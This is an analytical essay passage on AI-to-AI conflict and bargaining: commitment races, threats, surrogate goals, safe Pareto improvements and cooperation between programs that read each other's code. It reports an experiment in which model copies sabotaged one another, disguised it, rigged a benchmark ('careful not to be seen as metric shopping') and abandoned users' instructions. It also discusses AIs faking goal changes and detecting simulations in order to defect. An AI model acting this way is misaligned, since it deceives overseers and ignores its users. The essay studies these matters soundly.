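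Even rivals without such technology often avoid fighting. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues that powerful agents with different goals mostly end up helping, avoiding or ignoring one another. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves roam near their young, probably because the wolves keep other predators away. The wolves leave the young alone and catch rodents more easily near the monkeys. Humans and jellyfish harm each other now and then, but swimming elsewhere is easier for humans than exterminating jellyfish. Large companies, and even criminal gangs, more often look for new markets than try to destroy their competitors. According to the essay, this is because a campaign to destroy others usually gets harder the longer it goes on, as the victims adapt and retaliate.

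The essay is about AI and humans, but its argument applies at least as well to superintelligences of similar strength, which could retaliate much more effectively than humans. The examples show that rivals can often coexist without contracts or any way to read each other's minds. But counting peaceful relationships in nature makes rivalry look safer than it is, because most species that ignore each other don't want the same things, and species that lost a contest badly enough are extinct and so not counted. Two superintelligences with ambitious goals would probably both want energy, computing hardware and raw materials, whatever else they wanted, so they could avoid each other only while there was enough for both.

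Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), of the Center on Long-Term Risk, give the most systematic answer to the optimists in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that humans can.) They concede a good deal, citing a theorem by Kalai and colleagues (2010). If agents have no secrets from each other, can make commitments conditional on one another's, and can draw lots together, then they can reach in equilibrium any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself alone. Wei Dai's die roll would then work, since A could commit to respect the result on condition that B did the same.

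Secrets don't have to lead to a fight either. Sometimes it is enough that agents can prove their strength. The strongest agents will prove theirs, so silence becomes a sign of weakness, which gives the next strongest a reason to prove theirs, and so on. This fails if the proof would also expose a vulnerability, as with Japan's war plan. In that case, an agent could wait to disclose its secret until its rival had made a binding commitment not to exploit it. Or each agent could send a copy of itself to inspect the other's copy and report back only what the agents needed to strike a bargain. Clifton and DiGiovanni have shown in separate work that agents with these abilities always have an efficient equilibrium available.

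These theorems are the best support for Yudkowsky's view, but they assume the abilities in question. Clifton and colleagues give three reasons why real AIs might lack them:

- AIs may become able to start a destructive conflict well before they can redesign themselves or understand each other's inner workings. In the meantime they may be little better than humans at making credible promises.
- Building a more transparent successor may be slow and difficult. An agent that took the time to do it could fall behind rivals that didn't bother.
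- Some minds may be too complex to summarise. The only way to learn how hard a vast AI civilisation would fight might be to run expensive simulations of it, and it might be impossible to verify that it had disclosed everything relevant.

The first two are mainly problems of the early years, and they seem the most worrying. Power would also be shifting fastest then, so agents would most need binding promises while their means of making them were still weakest. The third could last indefinitely, but it is more speculative, and agents might often get by with rough estimates. In the table above, if each side would lose the equivalent of 25% of the prize by fighting, the two estimates can differ by nearly 50 percentage points before a deal becomes impossible.

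Partial progress towards credible commitment could make matters worse. Clifton and colleagues note that agents that can make somewhat more credible commitments may use them to threaten each other more often. Even perfect commitment wouldn't remove every problem, because both agents would still have to choose the same peaceful equilibrium. Two agents might each commit to accepting only a split that favours them before learning what the other had done, and find that their demands were incompatible.

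The optimists have shown that very capable agents could avoid wasteful wars, but nobody has shown that they would acquire the means in time.

### When fighting costs the agents little

All of this assumes that the agents regard war as a loss, but Clifton and colleagues point out that some might not. A purely spiteful agent wants its rival to do as badly as possible. An unforgiving one would rather punish its rival forever than accept any settlement but the one it prefers. Clifton and colleagues consider such extremes unlikely, but milder versions of these preferences still make deals harder to find.

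In the original example, suppose each agent counts a loss to its rival as half as good as an equal gain for itself. The damage war does to its rival then partly makes up for the damage to itself, so the bargaining range shrinks from 50–70 to about 57–63. If each agent cares as much about hurting its rival as about helping itself, only a 60–40 split remains, and both are indifferent between it and war. A misunderstanding that would have been harmless in the original range could then easily lead to a fight. A taste for gambling also narrows the range, since war is a gamble.

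Agents could acquire spiteful preferences in training. If developers select the agents that do best relative to others, an agent can benefit by giving up some of its own score to lower a rival's by more. Biologists have found conditions in which spite can evolve for much the same reason. An AI that learns its preferences from human behaviour might also pick up human biases that make conflict more likely, including ones that people would disown on reflection. Developers could avoid some of this by removing training environments that reward harm to others. It is hard to know how much such training would affect a superintelligence, but spite would not go away just because an agent became smarter. A smarter agent is better at finding deals that suit its preferences, but fewer deals suit a spiteful agent.

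### Three agents with incompatible instructions

In a small-scale example of such a conflict, Anthropic had three copies of a model each rewrite the same program in a different language. The prize was close to indivisible because only one version could end up running. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic did 120 runs with each model it tested.

The agents sabotaged one another more aggressively over time, and some disguised what they were doing. Anthropic counted a conflict as settled by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed to a resolution. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models were settled within two hours, and Mythos 5 had a truce rate of 98%.

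Information clearly mattered, since many truces came after the agents realised that the others had different instructions and were not hostile. They then apologised, cleaned up their sabotage and asked for a human to step in. This resembles Fearon's account, in which disclosure makes a deal possible. But his account also requires a good reason to keep the information secret, and it is hard to see what an agent would have lost here by stating its instructions at the start. Anthropic attributes the worst behaviour, by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, to repeatedly failing to consider the goals of others. That is a failure of reasoning, so those fights are poor evidence that rational agents would fight.

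In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to settle the matter by testing how well the program performed in each language, with the winner keeping the codebase. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". This is a mild example of the incentive to misrepresent. When Rust won, the other two agents conceded and gave up on their users' instructions.

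The contest worked much like Wei Dai's die roll, except that the losers kept their word though nobody forced them to. An agent that cared only about its instructions would have had a reason to resume the fight. Perhaps the models have learned to honour agreements even when breaking them would serve their goals, and a superintelligence with the same disposition would have a partial solution to the commitment problem. Or perhaps they never cared much about which language won. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and neither would please a user who had expected the agent to follow instructions or ask before abandoning them. Anthropic warns that such autonomy has benefits but reduces human oversight.

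Mythos 5's high truce rate is encouraging, but it comes from copies of one model with little at stake, and they may have found each other unusually easy to understand. Anthropic also does not find that models get steadily better at making peace as their other capabilities improve. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force before giving back control and agreeing to a truce. An agent can give back control of a codebase, but a superintelligence that had destroyed its rival could not undo the attack.

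## Threats and the rush to commit first

Binding promises would prevent many fights, but an agent that can bind itself to a promise can also bind itself to a threat. Both are commitments, meaning that the agent binds its own future actions in a way others can see and believe. Transparency would make promises easier to trust, but *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that it might also make aggressive commitments more credible and so more attractive.

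### Threats and offers

To threaten someone is to announce that you will harm them unless they comply, when you would otherwise have no interest in doing so. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on negative ads about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. If Bob defies the threat and Alice carries it out, both are worse off than if she had never approached him. This distinguishes the threat from an offer to buy his business, which Bob could turn down without ending up worse off.

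This test depends on what would have happened if the parties had never dealt with each other, and they may disagree about that. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes two agents that must split $100 and get nothing if they can't agree. Refusing to settle for less than $80 seems close to blackmail, while holding out for $50 seems reasonable. A barista who won't hand over a latte without payment is also setting a condition, but people don't usually call that blackmail.

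Threats are often hard to believe because carrying them out usually harms the threatener too. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models a target that can give up an amount R or refuse, and a threatener that can respond to a refusal by inflicting harm T at some loss to itself. Once the target has refused, the threatener only loses by carrying out the threat, so if the target knows this, it will refuse. But the threatener may have hidden reasons to go through with it, such as protecting its reputation. If the target thinks the chance of this is p, it should give in when R < pT. For example, giving up 10 to avoid a harm of 100 makes sense if p is above 10%. If the harm is astronomical, even a one-in-a-trillion chance could be enough, which Miller and colleagues discuss as Pascal's mugging.

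### The game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, each hoping the other will swerve. A's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | B yields | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A stands firm | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, the best choice here depends on what the other player does. A should stand firm if B will yield, and yield if B will stand firm. In two equilibria, one player yields and the other stands firm, and each player prefers the one in which the other yields. In a third, each stands firm half the time, so they crash in one game out of four and get 2 each on average.

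If A throws its steering wheel out of the window while B is watching, B can only yield and get 1 or crash and get 0, so B yields and A gets 4. B would like to do the same to A, so each wants to commit before the other does. If both throw out their steering wheels before either has seen the other do it, they crash.

### The commitment race

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that powerful AIs could be drawn into a race to commit first. The argument starts from agents that care only about the consequences of their actions, not about how they came to face a choice. Such an agent will threaten others whenever it expects them to give in without retaliating, and will itself give in to credible threats unless it is worried about its reputation. Kokotajlo describes these agents as both bullies and cowards. The first of them to commit can largely dictate what the others do.

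Being first here depends on how little an agent has learned about its rival when it commits, rather than on clock time. Once an agent knows that its rival has committed to standing firm, its best response is to yield. If it commits before finding out, the rival will have to adapt instead. An agent may therefore gain by committing before it has thought much or learned anything about its rival.

With the payoffs above, the temptation to commit blindly depends on q, the chance that the rival does so. An agent that commits blindly gets 4 if the rival looks first and 0 if it doesn't, for an expected payoff of 4(1 − q). An agent that looks first gets 1 if the rival commits blindly and 3 if the rival also looks first, assuming both would then yield, for an expected payoff of 3 − 2q. Committing blindly is therefore better whenever q is below 50%, and its advantage grows as the rival becomes more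 likely to look first.

Even agents that want to be fair could end up in this position. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each commit early on to punishing bullies but define bullying differently. One objects to any demand that exceeds the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units of energy, and B has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. Kalai–Smorodinsky gives A 67 and B 33, or two-thirds of each side's maximum. If A has committed to the second rule and B to the first, together they demand 117 units, and each sees the other as a bully it must punish.

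Kokotajlo argues that agents may bind themselves before they are wise enough to see this danger, even if they later become superintelligent, because the race rewards them for committing when they are young and know little. Costly threats are fairly rare among humans, but this may not hold for AIs. An AI might be able to commit itself for life by changing its code, which humans can't do at will, and some AIs may be harder to retaliate against than humans are.

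The argument may hold even if early AIs are bad at making their commitments credible, because an AI could bind itself now and prove it years later, when it meets a rival that can read its code. Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, and no one has observed one between AIs that could bind themselves in this way.

### Three ways out of the race

An agent could make its commitment conditional on what the other agent does. In chicken, A could commit to yielding if B yields and standing firm if B stands firm. B then gets 3 by yielding and 0 by standing firm, so it yields, and both get 3. (If both agents do this, each needs a way to work out what the other will do, which is the subject of program games.)

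This works well in chicken because yielding together is an obvious compromise. Many bargains, such as the one over the two rules for dividing energy, have no such compromise. Even in chicken, agreement can fail. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that each player may be confident that the other will yield. Each then expects a payoff of 4, and no agreement can give both players that much.

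An agent could also refuse to give in to threats. If potential threateners know this, most of them have nothing to gain by threatening it. But the agent has to define what counts as a threat, and the two fair-minded AIs got into trouble by committing to a definition too early. A softer policy is to accept unfair demands only some of the time. When A demands 67 units, B could accept with a probability just under 75%. If a fight would leave both with nothing, A then expects slightly less than the 50 that B considers fair, so A has nothing to gain from the demand. If A makes it anyway, they fight about a quarter of the time, rather than every time as they would if B always refused.

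Both versions of refusal deter only rivals that know about the policy before they commit, because a rival that has already committed will carry out its threat anyway. Baumann warns in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that threateners may also punish refusal to discourage others from trying it. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict on the whole, but considers the usual arguments for this overconfident.

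The third way out is updateless decision theory. Most agents choose the best action given what they now know. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have judged best before it learned anything about its situation. Faced with a driver who has thrown out the steering wheel, an ordinary agent yields, because a payoff of 1 is better than 0. An updateless agent may stand firm, because a policy of standing firm deters rivals that can predict it.

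Whether that policy is good depends on the rivals. Suppose a rival has a chance s of predicting the agent's policy and adapting to it, and otherwise commits blindly to standing firm. An agent that always stands firm gets 4s on average. An agent that yields to firm rivals gets 1, because rivals that predict this will also stand firm. Standing firm is therefore better if s is above 25%. But if two updateless agents both reach this conclusion about each other, they crash.

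Kokotajlo thinks becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so agents have a reason to do it as soon as possible. No real agent can foresee everything that follows from its beliefs, so it still has to decide how long to think before fixing its policy. Agents racing to commit first would then compete to stop thinking sooner.

### Aiming threats at something harmless

Another approach is to accept that some threats will be carried out and try to make them harmless. According to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it "surrogate goals" in a blog post the following year. In Baumann's example, an agent that fears being killed gives itself an equally strong fear of something meaningless, the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. This second fear is the surrogate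 goal, and the hope is that others will threaten to make the sphere rather than to kill the agent.

Suppose Bob has an AI agent that decides how to respond to Alice's threat. He makes the agent care as much about Alice burning her own money as about her running negative ads. The figures below are made up.

| What happens | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's agent gives in | +50 | −50 |
| It refuses and Alice runs the ads | −10 | −200 |
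| It refuses and Alice burns money | −10 | 0, though the agent treats it as −200 |

Suppose the agent gives in to 70% of threats and Alice always carries out her threat when it refuses. Threatening to run ads gains Alice 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 10 = 32 on average, and Bob loses 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 200 = 95. Threatening to burn money also gains Alice 32, but Bob loses only 35, because he still loses the market 70% of the time but is never harmed by the ads.

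Alice will go along with this if burning money costs her no more than the ads would and she believes the agent will give in just as often. If burning money cost her 15, the new threat would be worth only 30.5 and she would go back to the ads. Bob also needs a way to prove what his agent wants, because Alice would go back to the ads if she suspected that the agent was only pretending to care and could therefore refuse every time without harm to Bob.

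If both threats cost Alice the same, she has no reason to prefer either. Bob could make the surrogate threat slightly cheaper for her, but this also strengthens her position. In Baumann's model, if Alice's threat is fully credible and the two bargain over a payment, Bob's payment rises by half of whatever she saves. If she saves 4, he pays 2 more, which is small compared with the possible loss of 200 he avoids. If Bob doesn't know Alice's costs, he needs a wider margin to be confident that she will choose the harmless threat.

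Yudkowsky considered a similar idea and objected that the new goals wouldn't be stable. An agent that truly dreads platinum spheres has a reason to protect that goal with a further surrogate goal, or to stop caring about spheres so that nobody can use them to threaten it. Baumann suggests making the agent want to keep its new goals, and thinks an updateless agent wouldn't have this problem.

Surrogate goals may work less well in a society of many agents. If several agents care about the same forest, a threat to burn it puts pressure on all of them at once. If each has its own surrogate goal, a threatener may get more by threatening the forest than by threatening any one surrogate. Baumann proposes that agents with similar goals adopt similarly related surrogates, but he sees no obvious way to coordinate this.

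Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tried to give surrogate goals to language models, using 101 scenarios like the one with the ads. A simple prompt worked poorly, but fine-tuning worked well, as did a three-step method in which the model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into the ordinary threat it replaces, and responds to that in a fresh context. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. In scenarios that mentioned burning money without any threat, this method shifted the models' choices by about 1–5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. The models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, are now old, and some were inclined never to give in to threats until the researchers changed the prompt. More importantly, the experiments tested only the target, so they don't show whether a threatener would switch to the harmless threat.

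### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of what Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, call a safe Pareto improvement. This is a change to a game that leaves no player worse off, no matter how they would have played the original. In their main example, two countries both want a desert with large oil reserves. Each appoints a representative to decide whether to demand it. By default both countries raise armies, because an unarmed country could be invaded.

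| Representatives' choices | With armies | Without armies |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The countries agree to send their representatives without armies, each on condition that the other does the same. They also tell the representatives to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war. The representatives then face the same choice as before and should choose the same way, but a clash that would have meant war now gives each country 1. In the symmetric equilibrium, where each representative makes a demand a quarter of the time, each country's average rises from 0.75 to 1. The countries don't need to know how likely demands are to agree to this, since neither is worse off in any row.

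This assumes that representatives never choose an option that is worse than an alternative whatever the other representative does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Both assumptions seem mild, but they leave out what the countries might do beforehand. A country that expects clashes to be harmless has a reason to appoint a more aggressive representative. Bob is similarly tempted to choose an agent that refuses more often, and Alice may reject the arrangement if she foresees this.

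The representatives must also fear an outcome that does their own country no harm. Sauerberg and Oesterheld look for agreements that avoid this artificial fear by keeping the structure of the players' true payoffs. In one version of chicken, each player gets −9 if they crash and 3 if both yield, and if only one yields, it gets 1 and the winner gets 5. The second player can also concede completely, for payoffs of 8 and 0, but would never do so by default. With binding payments, the players can turn every payoff v into 0.5v + 2.5. If the first player wins, for example, the second concedes completely and receives 3 in return, so they get 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. If neither yields, they crash only about 42% of the time and otherwise both yield, for an average of −2 each. The players' incentives haven't changed, so they have no reason to play more aggressively than before.

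No such agreement exists for the simpler game of chicken above, even with payments. Yielding together already gives the highest possible total, so its payoffs must stay at 3 each. Any rescaling that keeps the 3s and makes the crash less bad would also reduce the winner's 4. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that an outside party can help by buying a contract whose value depends on how the players choose. Agreements then exist for almost any game in which the players' interests aren't completely opposed. Superintelligences would need to find an outsider rich enough to insure them, which may be easier in a world with many powerful agents than in one with two.

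*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) extends the approach to agents that do have expectations about how others will play. Their programs can renegotiate when a bargain fails and replace the result with something better for everyone. This could help agents whose commitments clash, but only if those commitments left room for renegotiation.

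### Changing one's own goals

Miller and colleagues argue that an AI might change its own goals much more drastically to get better deals. Agents normally have a strong reason not to do this. An AI that wants paperclips will make fewer of them if it starts wanting thumbtacks instead. But the change might still serve its original goal if it makes others treat the AI better. This can work only if the AI cares how others treat it and they can see at least part of what it wants.

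In the $100 split, an agent that has changed its goals so that it would truly rather get nothing than less than $80 will probably get $80, since the other agent prefers $20 to nothing. If both agents have made this change, both get nothing. This is the same problem as in chicken, except that the agents commit by changing their goals instead of throwing away their steering wheels.

Goal changes could also make agents more trustworthy. An AI that gives itself a strong dislike of breaking promises can make deals that others would otherwise refuse. However, complete honesty can hurt an AI. Miller and colleagues describe an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid only the fields if it can't tell which it is facing. An AI that can't lie will announce that its castle is strong whenever this is true,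 so if it stays silent, the attacker can infer that the castle is weak. If the AI loses 100 when the castle is destroyed and 10 when the fields are raided, an honest AI loses 50 on average, while one that everybody knows might lie loses only 10.

Despite their paper's title, Miller and colleagues accept that the orthogonality thesis holds in some environments. An AI with no serious rivals would have no reason to change its goals to gain a bargaining advantage. An AI that could make binding commitments about particular actions might not need to change its goals either, since such commitments would often achieve the same thing at less risk.

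The AI would gain even more by faking a change of goals, if its rivals didn't find out. It might sincerely change its goals but hide a program that later restores the old ones. Rivals would look for such tricks, and their suspicion would reduce what the AI could gain from even an honest change.

Sincerely adopting a new goal can also go badly wrong. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance by both adopting a goal that values paperclips and thumbtacks equally. A powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree because, by their new standard, the extra thumbtacks are worth more than the lost paperclips. The former paperclip maximiser has chosen each change freely and now opposes the only thing it originally wanted. It could have protected itself by refusing any later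 change that would lead to fewer paperclips, but its allies would then have had less reason to trust that it valued thumbtacks.

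## Cooperation between agents that can read each other's code

Some of the most useful commitments are conditional. In Wei Dai's example, A could promise to respect the die roll if B did the same, and in chicken, a driver could commit to yielding if the other yields. Two such promises seem circular because each depends on the other. The standard way to make them precise is a program game, in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's source code and then chooses a move. If a program never stops running, the rules can assign it a default move such as defection, as in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022).

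In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a Nash equilibrium in which players choose programs instead of moves. No player in such an equilibrium would gain by submitting a different program.

### Programs that recognise their own text

The simplest cooperative program is one that Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call CliqueBot:

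```
if the other program is identical to this one: cooperate
otherwise: defect
```

Suppose Bill and Rose both submit CliqueBot in the game with the caps, a prisoner's dilemma played only once. They get 2 each if both give and 1 each if both keep. If only one gives, the giver gets 0 and the other gets 3. Each program compares the two texts, finds that they match, and gives, so Bill and Rose get 2 each.

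If Rose submits anything else, the texts no longer match, so Bill's program moves on to its second line and keeps. Rose then gets 1 if her new program keeps and 0 if it gives, so she would have done better to stay with CliqueBot. The same is true for Bill, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even without a court or future rounds. Rose can't take advantage of Bill's generosity because changing her program also changes his move.

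But if Rose adds a single space to her program, the texts differ and both programs defect, even though nothing important has changed. Two CliqueBots also defect if one is written in C++ and the other in Python, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out. A program could carry a list of approved partners, but somebody would have to decide in advance which programs to include. Superintelligences from rival developers would almost certainly have different code, so they would need a less brittle way to recognize partners they can cooperate with.

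### Cooperation by proof

FairBot, the program in Levine's example, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and it doesn't matter how the opponent's code is written. No opponent can exploit FairBot as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, though the reason is less obvious. Each has to prove something about the other, which depends on what the other can prove about it, and so on. Barasz and colleagues explain why this apparent regress doesn't leave both without a proof, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. By Löb's theorem, a proof system that can prove "if statement S has a proof, then S is true" can also prove S. This condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because a consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove in general that whatever it proves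 is true.

Let A be the statement that Bill's FairBot cooperates with Rose's, and B the statement that Rose's cooperates with Bill's. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If A has a proof, Rose's program will find it and cooperate, so B is true.
2. If B has a proof, Bill's program will find it and cooperate, so A is true.
3. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can prove each part separately. So if "A and B" has a proof, both programs cooperate, and "A and B" is true.
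4. The proof system can establish all of this from the text of the two programs, which satisfies the condition in Löb's theorem.
5. "A and B" therefore has a proof, so both programs find one and cooperate.

Up to step 4, the argument shows only what would happen if a proof existed. Löb's theorem supplies the proof, and avoids the regress by using a sentence that refers to itself, roughly "if this sentence has a proof, both programs will cooperate". The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages, and their proof systems can differ to some extent.

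FairBot has no limit on the length of the proofs it considers, so no physical machine could run it. Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs with such a limit (first posted in 2016, published in 2019) and showed that they still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Searching for a proof by trying every possible string of symbols would take far too long, but programs that tried the known proof first would finish in a fraction of a second, according to Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*.

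FairBot also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, although it could safely exploit them. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against programs that always cooperate. Reading code can therefore help an agent find others to exploit as well as others to cooperate with.

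### A trusting program that defects

Critch and colleagues compare two programs that search for proofs up to a fixed length. The wary program defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, so it is a FairBot with a limit. The trusting program cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. If the limit is high enough, two wary programs cooperate with each other and two trusting programs defect against each other, even though the trusting program seems nicer because it cooperates by default and never exploits anyone. When Critch and colleagues presented the wary program to about 100 computer science students and faculty, around 95% guessed that it would defect against its copy.

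Löb's theorem explains both results. If there were a proof that two trusting programs defect, each would find it and defect, so the statement that they defect would be true. That satisfies the theorem's condition, so the proof exists and both defect. The prediction that triggers a program's response becomes self-fulfilling, and the program never makes its default move. Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions about to reveal their inner workings should first consider switching from a trusting policy to a wary one.

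In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved that when a wary program meets a trusting one, the wary one defects and the trusting one cooperates, which earlier work had left open. In their proof system, swapping the labels "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other and every proof into an equally long proof, so the two programs must make opposite moves. A wary program never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. The outcomes for some other pairs of short programs remain unknown, because they depend on how long a proof must be to show that another program's search for a proof has failed.

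These programs are only a few lines long, and experts still misjudged them. Agents with good intentions could therefore end up in conflict because of a detail in how their commitments work. But superintelligences would presumably be much better at working out such details before committing.

### Cooperation by simulation

A program could also predict its opponent's move by running the opponent's code, but two programs that simulate each other never finish. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program with which Caspar Oesterheld solved this problem in 2019. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the simulated opponent's move. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one of the simulated programs cooperates without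 starting a new simulation. The program simulating it then cooperates too, and so on up the chain, until both original programs cooperate. If ε is 5%, a chain contains 20 runs on average.

This makes the program slightly vulnerable. In the cap game, if Bill submits it and Rose submits one that always keeps, she gets 3 in 5% of games and 1 in the rest. Her average is 1.1, still much less than the 2 she would get by cooperating.

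The method becomes impractical with more players. With three players and ε at 5%, each run starts 1.9 new ones on average, so the number of runs grows exponentially. A program that knew it was in a simulation could also cooperate there and defect in the real game. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) addresses both problems with a shared source of random numbers. At each depth, either all runs cooperate without looking or none do, and the source doesn't tell a run how deep it is. A real agent might still find other clues that it was in a simulation.

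### Many stable bargains, including unfair ones

When agents can read each other's code, many outcomes besides mutual cooperation become stable. The theorem by Kalai and colleagues about reaching efficient outcomes is one of what game theorists call folk theorems, and Tennenholtz proved another for program games. If the programs can draw lots together, any achievable outcome, even an unfair one, is an equilibrium as long as it gives every player at least what it could guarantee itself if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. The programs that support such an outcome work like CliqueBot. Each one plays its part if the others are exactly the programs it expects, and otherwise it punishes whoever deviated.

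In the cap game, each player can guarantee itself a payoff of 1 by keeping. Suppose Bill's program accepts just one lottery, in which sometimes only Rose gives and otherwise both give. If Rose's program doesn't accept it too, Bill's program keeps.

| How often only Rose gives | Bill's average | Rose's average | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| 20% | 2.2 | 1.6 | Yes |
| 40% | 2.4 | 1.2 | Yes |
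| 50% | 2.5 | 1 | Yes, just |
| 60% | 2.6 | 0.8 | No, Rose would rather keep |

Rose can't agree to the lottery and then back out if she loses, because Bill's program reads hers before the draw. There are equally lopsided equilibria in her favour. Mutual keeping also remains an equilibrium, since if both programs always keep regardless of the other's code, neither player gains by switching programs. Transparency therefore adds equilibria but doesn't determine which one the players reach. If Bill can fix his program first, he can demand the 40% lottery and leave Rose to choose between expected payoffs of 1.2 and 1, which is another form of the commitment race.

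Something else, such as competition, would have to determine the choice. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations made up of eight programs, in which programs with above-average scores became more common. Full cooperation and full defection were both equilibria, but every population ended up fully cooperative. With a library of ten programs, 97.5% of populations did. This is encouraging for the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation is the obvious fair outcome. But none of the eight programs could propose a lopsided lottery like Bill's, so the result provides little evidence about whether competition would eliminate unfair bargains.

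### Revealing a secret only to a bound partner

The theorems above assume that agents have no private information besides their programs. DiGiovanni and Clifton extend them to agents that have other private information, using an example much like Japan's secret war plan. Country 1 offers to split a territory, and only Country 2 knows whether Country 2's army is strong. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors sent to assess its army would learn where it is.

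Suppose Country 1 would gain 5 by attacking the right place and lose 8 by attacking the wrong one. Without an inspection, it would lose 1.5 on average by attacking, so it won't try. After an inspection, it would gain 5 for certain. Country 2 may therefore refuse inspectors even if its army is strong. If Country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely, it makes a low offer, and Country 2 goes to war over the offer if its army is in fact strong.

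Country 2 needs to disclose its secret only to a rival that is bound not to exploit it. Its program therefore checks that Country 1's program reveals its own secrets in return and follows the agreed deal, which rules out a surprise attack. If Country 1's program fails either check, Country 2's program reveals nothing and punishes Country 1. With this kind of conditional disclosure, there is always an equilibrium in which the agents reach an efficient bargain, which isn't true if they can only disclose unconditionally. DiGiovanni and Clifton also build a program that does this by simulation, though an agent may gain slightly by submitting a different program. If ε is 1% and the highest possible payoff is 100, the expected gain is at most about 2.

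Sharing source code could reveal an agent's private information too early. To prevent this, an agent could keep its strategy and its private information in separate parts of its program and show only the strategy. Alternatively, copies of the agents could inspect each other in a sealed box that deletes its contents if either copy tries to send out anything that the programs don't allow. Both agents would need to trust the box, but it wouldn't have to make any decisions for them.

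### Whether real agents could verify each other

DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither current AI systems nor human institutions are transparent enough for this kind of cooperation. Today's most capable AI systems are neural networks, whose commitments may be implicit in a vast array of numbers. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that separately trained agents could understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinated.

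Agents may be able to cooperate without understanding each other perfectly. Duclaux and colleagues gave programs partial information about their opponents and varied the confidence threshold for cooperating. With a 50% threshold, programs could sustain full cooperation once they had 14% of the information needed to identify their opponent, or 7% if the information came from its code instead of its behaviour. With an 80% threshold, they needed 48% when the information came from behaviour, and at 47% every equilibrium was mutual defection. With a 100% threshold, they needed complete transparency. These figures come from a library of eight programs, so they don't show how well superintelligences would need to understand each other, but they suggest that a small loss of transparency could end cooperation abruptly.

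An agent could also let a short program make the decision, so that nobody would have to read its neural network. Language models are already fairly good at reading such programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed models 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84% after they scrambled every name. Newer models would probably do better. But the strategies came from a public library whose programmers weren't trying to fool anyone, and a rival might try to.

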